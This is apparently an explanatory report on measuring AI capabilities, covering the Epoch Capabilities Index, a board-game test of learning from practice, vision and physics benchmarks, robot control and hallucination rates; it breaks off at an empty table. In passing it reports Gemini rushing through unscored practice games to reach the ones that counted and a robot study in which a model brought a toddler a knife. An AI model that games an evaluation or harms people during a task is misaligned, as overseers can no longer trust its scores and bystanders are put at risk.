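This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score 12%, and one at 170 should score 88%. With a slope of 0.3, these scores would be close to 0% and 100%. A steep benchmark is good at distinguishing models near its difficulty, but it saturates quickly.

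A model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty are defined in terms of each other, so Epoch AI estimates all the values together, choosing the set that best fits the observed scores. For example, suppose that every benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and that model A, with a capability of 150, scores 50% on a benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty must also be 150. If model B scores 73% on it, B's capability must be about 160. If B then scores 27% on a harder benchmark that A never took, that benchmark's difficulty must be about 170. Chains like this let Epoch AI compare models that have no benchmark in common, including old and new models that no single benchmark could distinguish.

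The scores only have meaning relative to each other. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to get a convenient scale. The scale has no maximum, and a gain of 10 points is supposed to represent the same improvement anywhere on it. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, which can shift later as new results change the estimates for everything else.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, beating the previous high of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. One of those first reasoning models, o1-mini, scored about 137, and a rise of 14 points a year from there would give about 167 by November 2026. Fable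 5.2 is therefore ahead of the trend, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is only one data point.

These estimates are imprecise. In Epoch AI's earlier data, Claude Fable 5 scored 161, with a range of 158 to 169, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156, with a range of 153 to 164. The ranges overlap, so the order of the two models was somewhat uncertain. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new version that gives better-justified ranges and allows direct comparisons between models. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the new version gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

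Perfect scores cause a problem similar to the one zeros cause for Fourati. The S-shaped curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability. An analyst can treat the score as slightly below 100%, but the capability estimate can depend on how far below. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99% implies a capability 46 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% implies 69 points. Other benchmarks limit the effect on a model's overall estimate, but Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new version is still sensitive to this choice.

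### What one dimension hides

The ECI describes each model's capability with one number, so two models with very different strengths can get similar scores. To show such differences, Epoch AI also calculates separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all on the same scale as the main one. A mathematics score of 170 means a model does as well in mathematics as a typical model with an overall score of 170. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an analysis by Lee from before the change of method, put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164. Astra had a record 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

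The choice of benchmarks also implicitly weights the skills being measured. Epoch AI doesn't decide how much mathematics should count, but adding several mathematics benchmarks would probably make the index depend more on mathematical skill. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. It acknowledges that companies can train models to do well on particular benchmarks, and that a highly specialized model may score low despite excelling in its own field.

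Other aggregate scores, built from different items, can rank a different model first. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2, while Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on their benchmark but call it bad at software engineering. In Artificial Analysis's own tests, Fable 5.2 does better on factual knowledge and GPT-6.2 Astra does better at controlling robots, so the ranking depends on how much weight each test gets.

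The ECI also can't show how close a model is to AGI. No point on its scale represents human performance, and its method doesn't require a benchmark for each human ability. A model that couldn't store long-term memories could still set a record if few of the benchmarks tested this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

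## Learning and remembering

Long-term memory storage is the only one of the ten abilities on which both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues divide it into nine kinds of test:

| Kind of memory | Points | What the system must remember | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associations | 4 | Links between sights, sounds and words | The name of a person it met yesterday |
| | | A user's preferences | Following a correction in later conversations |
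| | | Procedures | Formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed this week |
| Meaning | 3 | Stories | The ending of a novel draft from yesterday |
| | | Films | The main conflict in a film from last weekend |
| | | Events and their context | The topic of yesterday's conversation with someone |
| Exact wording or layout | 3 | Short sequences | An address mentioned earlier today |
| | | Sets | A grocery list |
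| | | Designs | A simple layout reviewed yesterday |

Seven of the nine tests only require a system to recall something. The other two, on preferences and procedures, also require it to act differently because of what it remembers. *Continual Learning*, an essay about the checklist, treats storing experiences and learning from them as separate achievements. A home robot that remembers which plants it watered last week has stored a fact, but it has learned only if it also works out how much water each plant needs. A system could therefore earn most of the points for memory storage and still be unable to learn a job.

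A program that saves notes could also answer most of these questions. ChatGPT could already save notes when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the zero probably reflects a judgment that such workarounds don't count as memory.

### Holding information within a session

A language model receives the text of a session as tokens and calculates a set of numbers for each one, which it can use when it processes later tokens. This lets it use a fact from the first page of a document when it reaches the last, or learn a new rule from a single example. The model itself doesn't change, so it keeps nothing once the session ends.

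For Llama 3.1 405B, the stored numbers take up about half a megabyte per token, or 66 gigabytes for a full context window of 128,000 tokens. In the standard design, the model also compares each token with all the earlier ones, so four times as much text requires about sixteen times as many comparisons.

The largest context windows now hold about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. A job that involves reading, hearing and writing 20,000 words a day would fill one in 37 working days.

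A fuller context window can also make a model perform worse. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a benchmark in which models play a complex board game several times. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when its harness summarized older text after 250,000 tokens than when it did so only once the window was about 90% full. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the earlier summaries. Some models evidently make better use of a long record than others. The programmer Simon Willison thinks OpenAI may have overcome one of the persistent problems with long contexts in GPT-6 Astra.

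### Saving notes to reread later

The memory features in leading products mostly work by saving text. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a list of saved facts about each user in 2024, and in April 2025 it let ChatGPT use earlier conversations too. Anthropic and Google have added similar features to Claude and Gemini. The software can insert a short list of notes at the start of every session, or search a larger collection for notes that seem relevant to the user's message, and the model then processes them like any other text.

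A thousand words of notes add only about 1,300 tokens to a session. People can read, correct or delete the notes, and a company can give the same notes to many copies of a model at once.

The hard part of keeping notes is deciding what to write down, when to revise it and when to look it up. Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit its board-game benchmark, found in July 2026 that models left contradictions in their notes and tended to record irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. The auditors suggested making the models reorganize their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it wanted to measure whether models would do this on their own.

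### Changing the weights after deployment

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that it learns in training. In each training step, software measures the error in the model's output and calculates how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger. It then adjusts every weight to reduce the error:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error

During training, a small number called the learning rate limits the size of each change to a model's weights. Companies normally stop training a model before they release it, so a model that makes the same mistake with a thousand users has the same weights afterward.

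Continuing to train a model after its release isn't difficult in itself, but a model uses the same weights for many skills, so training on one customer's habits can damage skills that the new examples don't involve. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They can reduce it by mixing old training examples with the new ones, but this makes every update more expensive. Companies may also have to retest the model after each update.

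Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a long-term memory might take the form of a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that can be trained while the model's original weights stay fixed. Suppose one part of a model is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. The adapter adds to it the product of two smaller tables, one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096. Together these have 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many as the original table. A company could keep an adapter for each customer and remove any that went wrong. But nobody can check what an adapter has learned by reading it, as they could with a written note.

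An MIT team led by Adam Zweiger and Jyothish Pari tried a version of this in 2025. They trained a small model to write its own study material about a passage and then update its weights using that material. After the update, it correctly answered 47% of questions about the passage without seeing it again, up from 33% before. But as the team added more passages, the model got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

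### Practicing a board game

Tests of whether AI systems improve with practice are fairly new. In June 2026, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues wrote in *Continual Learning Bench* that no high-quality benchmark for learning from sequential experience existed, and introduced one. Epoch AI published EBR-bench in July.

Epoch AI wanted such a test for both economic and safety reasons. A system that could learn on the job might become useful at work it initially did badly. It might also acquire dangerous capabilities after the developer had finished testing and released it.

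In Earthborne Rangers, the player explores a wilderness, overcomes obstacles and pursues objectives. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorized it. It consists almost entirely of cards, so a model's poor vision shouldn't matter much. Epoch AI uses only the first five in-game days, which take an experienced person two to four hours, and counts how many of 21 objectives the player achieves.

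A model normally plays ten times. It can consult the rules, a card database and a map, and it can keep notes. Its score is the better of its last two playthroughs. It is told this at the start, so it can use the first eight to experiment. The harness summarizes older text several times in each playthrough, and the model's weights never change, so anything the model learns lasts only if it is in the notes or the summaries.

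Much of the skill lies in avoiding fatigue. Each point of fatigue removes a card from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 points per round and gets about 15 rounds in a day, while a random player takes 3.5 points per round and gets only about five. In the first tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points per round and got about eight rounds, so they had far fewer rounds than an expert in which to pursue objectives.

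Those two models and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs, according to Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). They explored very little. Players build a deck before each playthrough, and even a rough classification gives 32 deck types, but every model tested used a single type for at least half of its practice. Gemini also rushed through playthroughs 21 to 24 to reach the ones that counted. The newer models scored somewhat higher than those of a year earlier, but only because they started out better.

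Epoch AI also gave the models a strategy guide from an experienced player. The guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, and the models still scored far below the expert's 20. Poor notes were therefore only part of the problem, since the models also struggled to use good advice. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

### Results since July

Epoch AI later introduced a more direct measure of learning. It runs each model again with only two playthroughs, both of which count, and subtracts that score from the score after ten. A model that achieves 12 objectives after ten playthroughs and 9 with only two has a learning score of 3. A negative score means the model did worse in the longer run than in the shorter one.

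| Date in 2026 | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 1 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No improvement over 30 playthroughs |
| End of July | Leading models | Learning scores near zero or negative |
| October | Claude Opus 5.5, in one setting | Gain of 5 objectives |
| October | Other leading models | Gains of 2 to 3 objectives |
| Later | Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Fable 5.2 | Gains almost as large as people's |

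The last result comes from *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, by Benjamin Ou, a researcher at Epoch AI. Ou calls these three models the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier gain of 5 objectives for Opus 5.5, unless that gain depended on the particular setting.

For the human comparison, Epoch AI recruited 15 people from its researchers' personal and professional networks, and two dropped out early. The participants had varied experience of games, including this one. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus bonuses for high scores, so they had good reason to try. However, they don't represent people in general.

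People can't become beginners again, so Epoch AI measures their learning differently, by subtracting each person's best score in the first two playthroughs from their best score in the last two. This may exaggerate how much people learn, because they knew that the early playthroughs didn't count, whereas the models in the short runs were told that theirs did. But Epoch AI reviewed the records of play and found nobody who treated the early playthroughs as throwaways.

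A model can score high without learning much. GPT-6 Astra achieved all 21 objectives in more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page that lists his reports. It did so by exploiting one card that let it avoid most fatigue and travel problems. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to measure broad improvement, not whether a model could find one trick. The ban seems reasonable for that purpose, although finding and remembering a trick is also a kind of learning.

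The benchmark changed in other ways between July and the fall. For example, since August 21 the instructions have stated more clearly that models must discover the objectives themselves. Epoch AI also cut its larger experiments from ten runs per model to five. These changes make the size of the improvement uncertain, but a change from no gain to several objectives is too large to dismiss.

It is also unclear how long the improvement would continue. Epoch AI tried runs of 18 playthroughs but dropped them in September because the extra practice had little effect. The newest models might benefit more from it.

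### The dispute over on-the-job learning

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a June 2025 essay that the lack of continual learning would keep AI from replacing most office workers. In his view, people are valuable at work largely because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practice. He had tried to use language models for tasks such as editing transcripts, but found them mediocre and had no good way to coach them. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next.

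The saxophone is a strong example because breath control is very hard to put into words. Much office knowledge is easier to write down, such as which client dislikes phone calls or where a company keeps its contracts. Patel's argument is more convincing for skills such as editorial taste, which an editor may recognize in many small decisions without being able to state the rules.

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, think the problem of continual learning is solvable. In support, they quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who suggested in August 2025 that companies might train models specifically to learn within their context, or even update the weights while a model reads. They think incremental research can probably close the other gaps in GPT-5's profile. They expect continual learning to require a "standard breakthrough," comparable to the first reasoning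 models, but probably not a change as fundamental as the architecture behind today's language models. They agree with Patel that long contexts are impractical over weeks or months.

*Continual Learning* drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same zero. It argued that forecasters have no trend to extend when an ability shows no measurable progress, so any confident date for AGI is an illusion. This was a fair objection in 2025, but EBR-bench now shows some measurable progress. One possible reply is that the gains come from notes and summaries, and don't indicate when models will be able to update their weights safely.

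Other evidence also suggests that the gap is closing. *EdgeBench*, from ByteDance Seed, a research group at TikTok's parent company, reports that the speed at which AI agents learn in realistic tasks has doubled about every three months across generations of models. If that continued for a year, the speed would increase sixteenfold. But an agent can raise its score during a long task simply by trying more solutions, which is useful but doesn't show that it will remember anything in the next task.

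The results of Hong's test of real work tasks fit Patel's prediction. Even Claude Fable 5.2, which had improved substantially at the board game, fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees. But a model can also fail at a job because it reasons badly or misunderstands the assignment.

### How much experience people and models need

Models need far more experience to learn than people do. A child may hear or read about 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 100,000 times as many. This comparison somewhat exaggerates people's advantage, because the model also learned programming, several languages and a great deal of science, and because a child also learns from sights, sounds and touch.

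After training, the difference between people and models can be much smaller. In EBR-bench, both get the same ten playthroughs, and the best models now improve almost as much as people do. In the unfamiliar games from ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra needed less experience than people did. An earlier study, *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025), also found measurable learning in word-based games, although it had only eight people for comparison.

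These results all concern learning without changing the weights. A model can pick up a rule from one example during a session, but it usually takes many examples to teach it the same rule reliably by updating its weights. People can often remember a single correction for years. A model can come close to this if it writes the correction down and finds the note at the right time, but this is more difficult when the lesson is hard to put into words.

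### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Patel's claim is about jobs, so a board game can't settle it. In EBR-bench, a model plays the same five days of the game repeatedly and counts the same 21 objectives each time. An employee's tasks change from week to week, and the feedback may be late or vague, as when a client doesn't reply.

A better test would give an AI system and several new employees the same job for six months, with the same feedback. The testers would record each one's weekly errors, how much of a manager's time each needed and what the system cost to run. They could also give some of the later work to a fresh copy of the system, with no notes from the earlier months. If the experienced copy did no better than the fresh one, it would have learned nothing useful from the job.

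If the system improved as quickly as the new employees and was still improving after six months, notes and long contexts would be enough for that job, and Patel would be wrong about that job. If it learned the written rules in the first few weeks but then stopped improving while the employees kept getting better, his argument would be much stronger. The testers could then train an adapter on the system's first six months of work. If the system started improving again without losing its older skills, frozen weights would probably have been the obstacle.

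## Seeing, hearing and acting in the physical world

GPT-5 lost 43 points on Hendrycks and colleagues' checklist. Long-term memory storage accounts for 10 of them. Sight, hearing and speed account for 23, including the parts of working memory that involve images and sounds. The checklist has no item for controlling a body, another weakness of language models in 2025.

### Reasoning about pictures

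SPACE, a test from Apple, measures spatial reasoning with tasks such as mentally rotating a shape. Khoja and Hiscott report that, on part of the test, people averaged 88.9%, GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 43.8%, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 70.8%. Models therefore closed 60% of the gap with people in 15 months. At that pace they would have matched the average person by about June 2026, but a trend based on two scores is weak evidence about today's systems.

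Khoja and Hiscott compare the vision of earlier models to that of a person who sees a picture for a fraction of a second, long enough to recognize a dog but not to count a flock of birds. Models had improved by 2025 but still performed worse on diagrams and screenshots than on simple natural images.

GPT-6 Astra seems to have improved further. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes demonstrations in which Astra built three-dimensional computer models of a house, a circuit board and a car's transmission. But OpenAI chose these examples, and they don't show how often Astra fails.

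### When a reasoning failure is a failure of sight

Raven's Progressive Matrices is an intelligence test in which each puzzle is a grid of figures with one missing. The test taker has to infer the pattern and choose the figure that completes it. Khoja and Hiscott report that the models of 2025 did worse than most people when given the puzzles as pictures. When the top models got written descriptions of the same puzzles, they scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. The logic was the same in both versions, so much of the difficulty must have been in getting information from the pictures.

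The written version may also make the reasoning easier. Whoever writes "two black triangles, then three" has already decided that number, color and shape matter and has left everything else out. Someone who sees only the picture has to make that decision, which is arguably part of the reasoning. Testers could separate errors of sight from errors of reasoning by asking a model to describe the picture before solving the puzzle. A wrong description would suggest that the model misread the picture, and a wrong answer after a good description would suggest that its reasoning failed.

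An engineer also enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic. People would hardly notice the difference, but models' scores dropped sharply. Khoja and Hiscott take this drop as more evidence of weak perception. But a grid twice as wide and twice as tall has four times as many cells, so the models may have struggled with the longer input rather than with sight itself. GPT-6 Astra can reduce that burden. ARC Prize found that it condensed the scenes in ARC-AGI-3's games into a compact notation of its own.

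A checklist can count poor vision against a model more than once. In Hendrycks and colleagues' checklist, a model that misreads images can lose points for induction, visual processing and visual working memory, which are worth 18 points in total.

### Keeping track of space

In MindCube, a model sees a few views of a scene and answers questions about the positions of things outside the current view. Khoja and Hiscott treat it as a test of visual working memory, because the model has to combine the views and remember the layout. GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%, both below the human average.

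In October 2026, four leading language models beat specialized robot software at spatial understanding in RoboColiseum, a set of simulated robot tasks, according to *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest total score of the four, 76.28%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 75.99%. These results compare machines only with other machines, so they don't show whether the models have reached human level.

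All four models did worse when the testers added noise to the images or covered part of the lens. 新智元 reports drops of 0.20 to 0.77 points and calls this a fatal weakness. If those points are on the same scale as the totals, though, the effect is trivial.

Memory mattered more. With a record of its earlier moves, GPT-6 Astra put blocks into a box in all four layouts the testers tried. Without the record, it succeeded in only two. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed movement.

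### Judging whether an event is possible

Infants look longer at events that break physical laws, so psychologists use looking time to study what infants expect. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method for AI with 1,416 computer-generated videos, each about ten seconds long. The videos test whether a model understands that objects still exist when out of sight, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and can't pass through each other.

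There are four videos of each scene. In one example, a ball rolls down a path. If a brick is in the way, the ball should hit it and change course. Otherwise it should keep going. Two of the videos show these outcomes and the other two swap them, so guessing earns 50%. To do better, a model has to consider the brick and the ball's path together, because neither alone shows whether the outcome is correct.

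People judged 96.4% of the videos correctly, and 92.4% in a harder set whose answers Bordes and colleagues keep secret. These figures come from a majority vote of three people on each video. If their mistakes were independent, a majority score of 96.4% would mean each person was right about 89% of the time, which is still far better than any model in the study.

| | Original IntPhys test | IntPhys 2, secret answers |
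|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA (Meta) | 98.3% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 (Meta) | 87.2% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 56.4% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Not listed | 53.2% |

The two V-JEPA models learn by predicting missing parts of videos. V-JEPA scored nearly perfectly on the original test, which used simple scenes, but its score fell almost to chance when the scenes became realistic and the camera moved. Anyone filling in a checklist from the original test would have marked this skill as achieved.

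*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports somewhat better results from June for models built to generate or represent video, rather than chatbots. Probes, small programs trained to tell possible videos from impossible ones using a model's internal calculations, were right about 55% to 68% of the time on IntPhys 2, so the models contained some of the necessary information. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026), from November, still describes language models that can process video as performing close to chance, but it cites earlier work for this. These results don't establish whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would pass.

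A model can also match people's average score while making different mistakes. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results on Physion, a test in which people and models watch about 1.5 seconds of a simulated scene and predict whether two objects will touch. V-JEPA 2 scored 73.2% and people scored 74.2%. Yet the model's majority answer over eight runs differed from the human majority on 26.4% of the videos. When the researchers split the human group at random, the two halves disagreed on only 4.8%.

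Two test takers with these scores and unrelated errors would disagree on about 39% of the videos, so the model did share some of people's difficulties. The differences depended on the type of scene:

| Type of scene | V-JEPA 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Linked objects | 75.6% | 63.8% |
| Rolling and sliding | 75.9% | 87.7% |
| Dominoes | 58.2% | 68.7% |

Based on correlational evidence, Li and colleagues suspect that people simulate what will happen next and that the model relies more on regularities in what it can see. The comparison favored the model in one way, because the researchers trained the part that gives the answers on about 8,000 examples. Whatever method the model uses, it is worse than people at predicting chains of events, and the average score conceals this.

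### Hearing and speech

GPT-5 earned 6 of the 10 points for auditory processing. It also lost points on working memory because it had trouble retaining sounds.

Khoja and Hiscott think that hearing has usually been easier for models to learn than sight, and that it lagged in 2025 because large companies gave it low priority. Their evidence is that Sesame AI, a startup that makes voice companions, had much better voice models than the leading companies. They expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gap through faster responses and better training data, such as recordings labeled for accents and emotional sounds.

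That forecast is plausible, but GPT-5's 6 points are too old to confirm or refute it. The checklist also leaves out a use of hearing that matters in a kitchen or a workshop, which is judging an object's shape and material from the sound of an impact. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* introduces a test of this kind, in which a model has to use both picture and sound to tell a possible event from an impossible one.

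### Reaction speed

GPT-5 earned 3 of the 10 points for speed. Khoja and Hiscott report that it was much faster than people at reading, writing and mathematics, but slower at some tasks that involved images, sounds or using a computer. It also sometimes reasoned at length about a problem that needed hardly any thought.

A person takes about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and some robot control has to be faster. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes an attempt to have GPT-6 Astra directly control a four-legged robot's walk at 50 commands a second, which left 20 milliseconds for each command. The model was too slow, and the attempt lasted only five seconds.

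People couldn't consciously choose 50 movements a second either. The spinal cord and the lower parts of the brain handle most of the details of walking. Engineers often divide the work in a similar way, with a large model that decides what to do and a fast controller that moves the joints. The large model still has to respond in less than a second for safe operation, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*.

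A system can have slow reactions and still finish a job quickly. In August 2025, Anthropic had teams of employees who were not robotics experts program a robot dog, and Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks alone. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 later did them alone, about 20 times faster than the fastest human team. Part of the job was working out how to connect to the robot, which requires technical knowledge more than quick reflexes.

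### Controlling a body

In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model practices five times and can keep only its notes and code. It then tries the task ten more times, with a different room, lighting and layout each time.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in all 40 attempts at four tasks: playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor, and walking to a goal without disturbing a package. Every other model was also perfect at the walking task. Astra succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks.

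Ordinary housework was much harder. In 90 attempts, the models together got five dishes into a dishwasher rack. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. Most adults would do both almost every time, so a score of 61 doesn't mean 61% of human skill. The test is also a simulation, and real cloth, water and hands may behave differently.

Real robots show a similar split between easy and delicate movements. 机器之心 reports that a robot arm controlled by GPT-6 Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from the robot-evaluation company Playground, finds that the best language model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a benchmark with real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115, mostly because of failed attempts. A single attempt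 apparently takes about three minutes and costs around $12.

Robot skills are improving quickly. Playground tracks five benchmarks. The share of their tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in the three months to November 2026.

The best-known result from a real workplace is for a Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, announced in Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put each in its place in a container. A second model kept track of the overall job, and the robot succeeded 96% of the time.

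According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind didn't disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line. If there were 25 trials, 96% would mean one failure, and the true success rate could easily be 85% or 99%. If the 96% refers to single brackets, the robot would fill a container of ten correctly only about two times in three. The trial also covered only one task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that in laboratory tests the model closed a toolbox 93% of the time, took down a hanging mug and set it on a table 75% of the time, and swept trash into a dustpan 52% of the time. Its predecessor scored 0%, 29% and 0% on the same tasks.

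Scores also depend on how a model connects to the robot, just as ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on the harness. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to control the joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller that can already move the robot. A score therefore means little unless the testers report what the controller did.

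### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and Meta's former chief AI scientist, regards physical understanding as the main thing today's AI lacks. People rarely write down what every child knows, such as that a cup falls when you let go of it, so a system that learns mainly from text misses much of this knowledge. By LeCun's estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in roughly two megabytes a second through the eyes. That totals about 100 trillion bytes, similar to all the text that a large language model trains on.

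LeCun argues that a system needs a world model to act sensibly. The model predicts the consequences of possible actions so that the system can choose between them. He thinks it should predict an abstract description of the scene rather than every pixel, because many details are unpredictable, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. The V-JEPA models follow this design.

Results on the original IntPhys test strongly supported LeCun. V-JEPA scored 98.3%, while a model that predicts pixels scored 59.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56.4%. V-JEPA's advantage almost disappeared on IntPhys 2, where all three kinds of model were close to chance. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* also found that models built to generate videos did about as well on IntPhys 2 as models that learn abstract descriptions.

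Khoja and Hiscott doubted that physical understanding needed a fundamental advance and expected it to improve as models improved in general. The robot results of late 2026 give this view some support. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. A month earlier, the four language models in RoboColiseum had all trailed a specialized system at tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

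General progress explains only part of the improvement, however. Playground predicted each model's robot rating from its coding scores, and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the prediction by 382 points, which means its odds of outscoring a rival were about nine times the predicted odds. Playground believes companies are now training their models specifically to control robots, but it can't confirm this from its data.

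The results support LeCun's claim that physical skill lags far behind skill with words, and he can still cite the dishwasher and the washing machine as examples. But they count against the stronger claim that language models can't acquire physical skill, because the models have improved so much in a few months.

### The case for leaving out bodily skill

A paralyzed person can be an excellent physicist, which supports Hendrycks and colleagues' decision to leave control of a body off their list. The robot results also support it, because a robot's score depends on its hands, its controller and the speed of its connection as well as on the model.

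The main argument for including it is that many failures with robots are failures of understanding. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five recent Claude models six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then as simulations in which the model controlled a robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but in the simulations they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. A checklist that relied on written questions would have missed this problem. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates are weak evidence of how often such failures would happen in a home.

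A checklist could include physical understanding but leave out motor skill. In the toddler test, for example, the robot's controller could reliably fetch whatever object the model chooses, so that only the choice counts. A case in RoboColiseum shows why this would help. A model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. It had the motor skill but lacked the knowledge of how people pick up a pot.

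## Judging one's own knowledge, reading people and finishing long projects

A model that doesn't know a fact can guess or decline to answer. Most tests of knowledge encourage guessing, because a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank one. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that penalizes wrong answers, so it measures both how much a model can recall and whether it declines to answer when it doesn't know.

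A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and declining to answer scores zero. The net score is the average multiplied by 100. A model with a 30% chance of being right loses 0.4 points on average by guessing (0.3 − 0.7), so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly.

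### What the hallucination rate measures

The current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also produces a "hallucination rate":

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions declined)

Correct answers don't appear in this formula, so the rate is not the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose two made-up models each face 100 questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
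|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% | 12% |
| Model B | 40 | 15 | 45 | 25% | 15% |

Model A has more than twice the hallucination rate of model B but gives fewer wrong answers, because it knows so much more.

The hallucination rate is easy to confuse with the share of all answers that are wrong. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from 2025, had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions that the model didn't get right, so about 40% of its answers were wrong. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports both figures but describes the hallucination rate as a share of all answers, which can't be right because the two figures add up to 142%.

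In the fall of 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest published rate, at 4%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy and net score imply a rate of about 69%. The table also gives rough estimates of how often each model was right and wrong, based on net scores and rankings.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct, out of all questions | Wrong, out of all questions |
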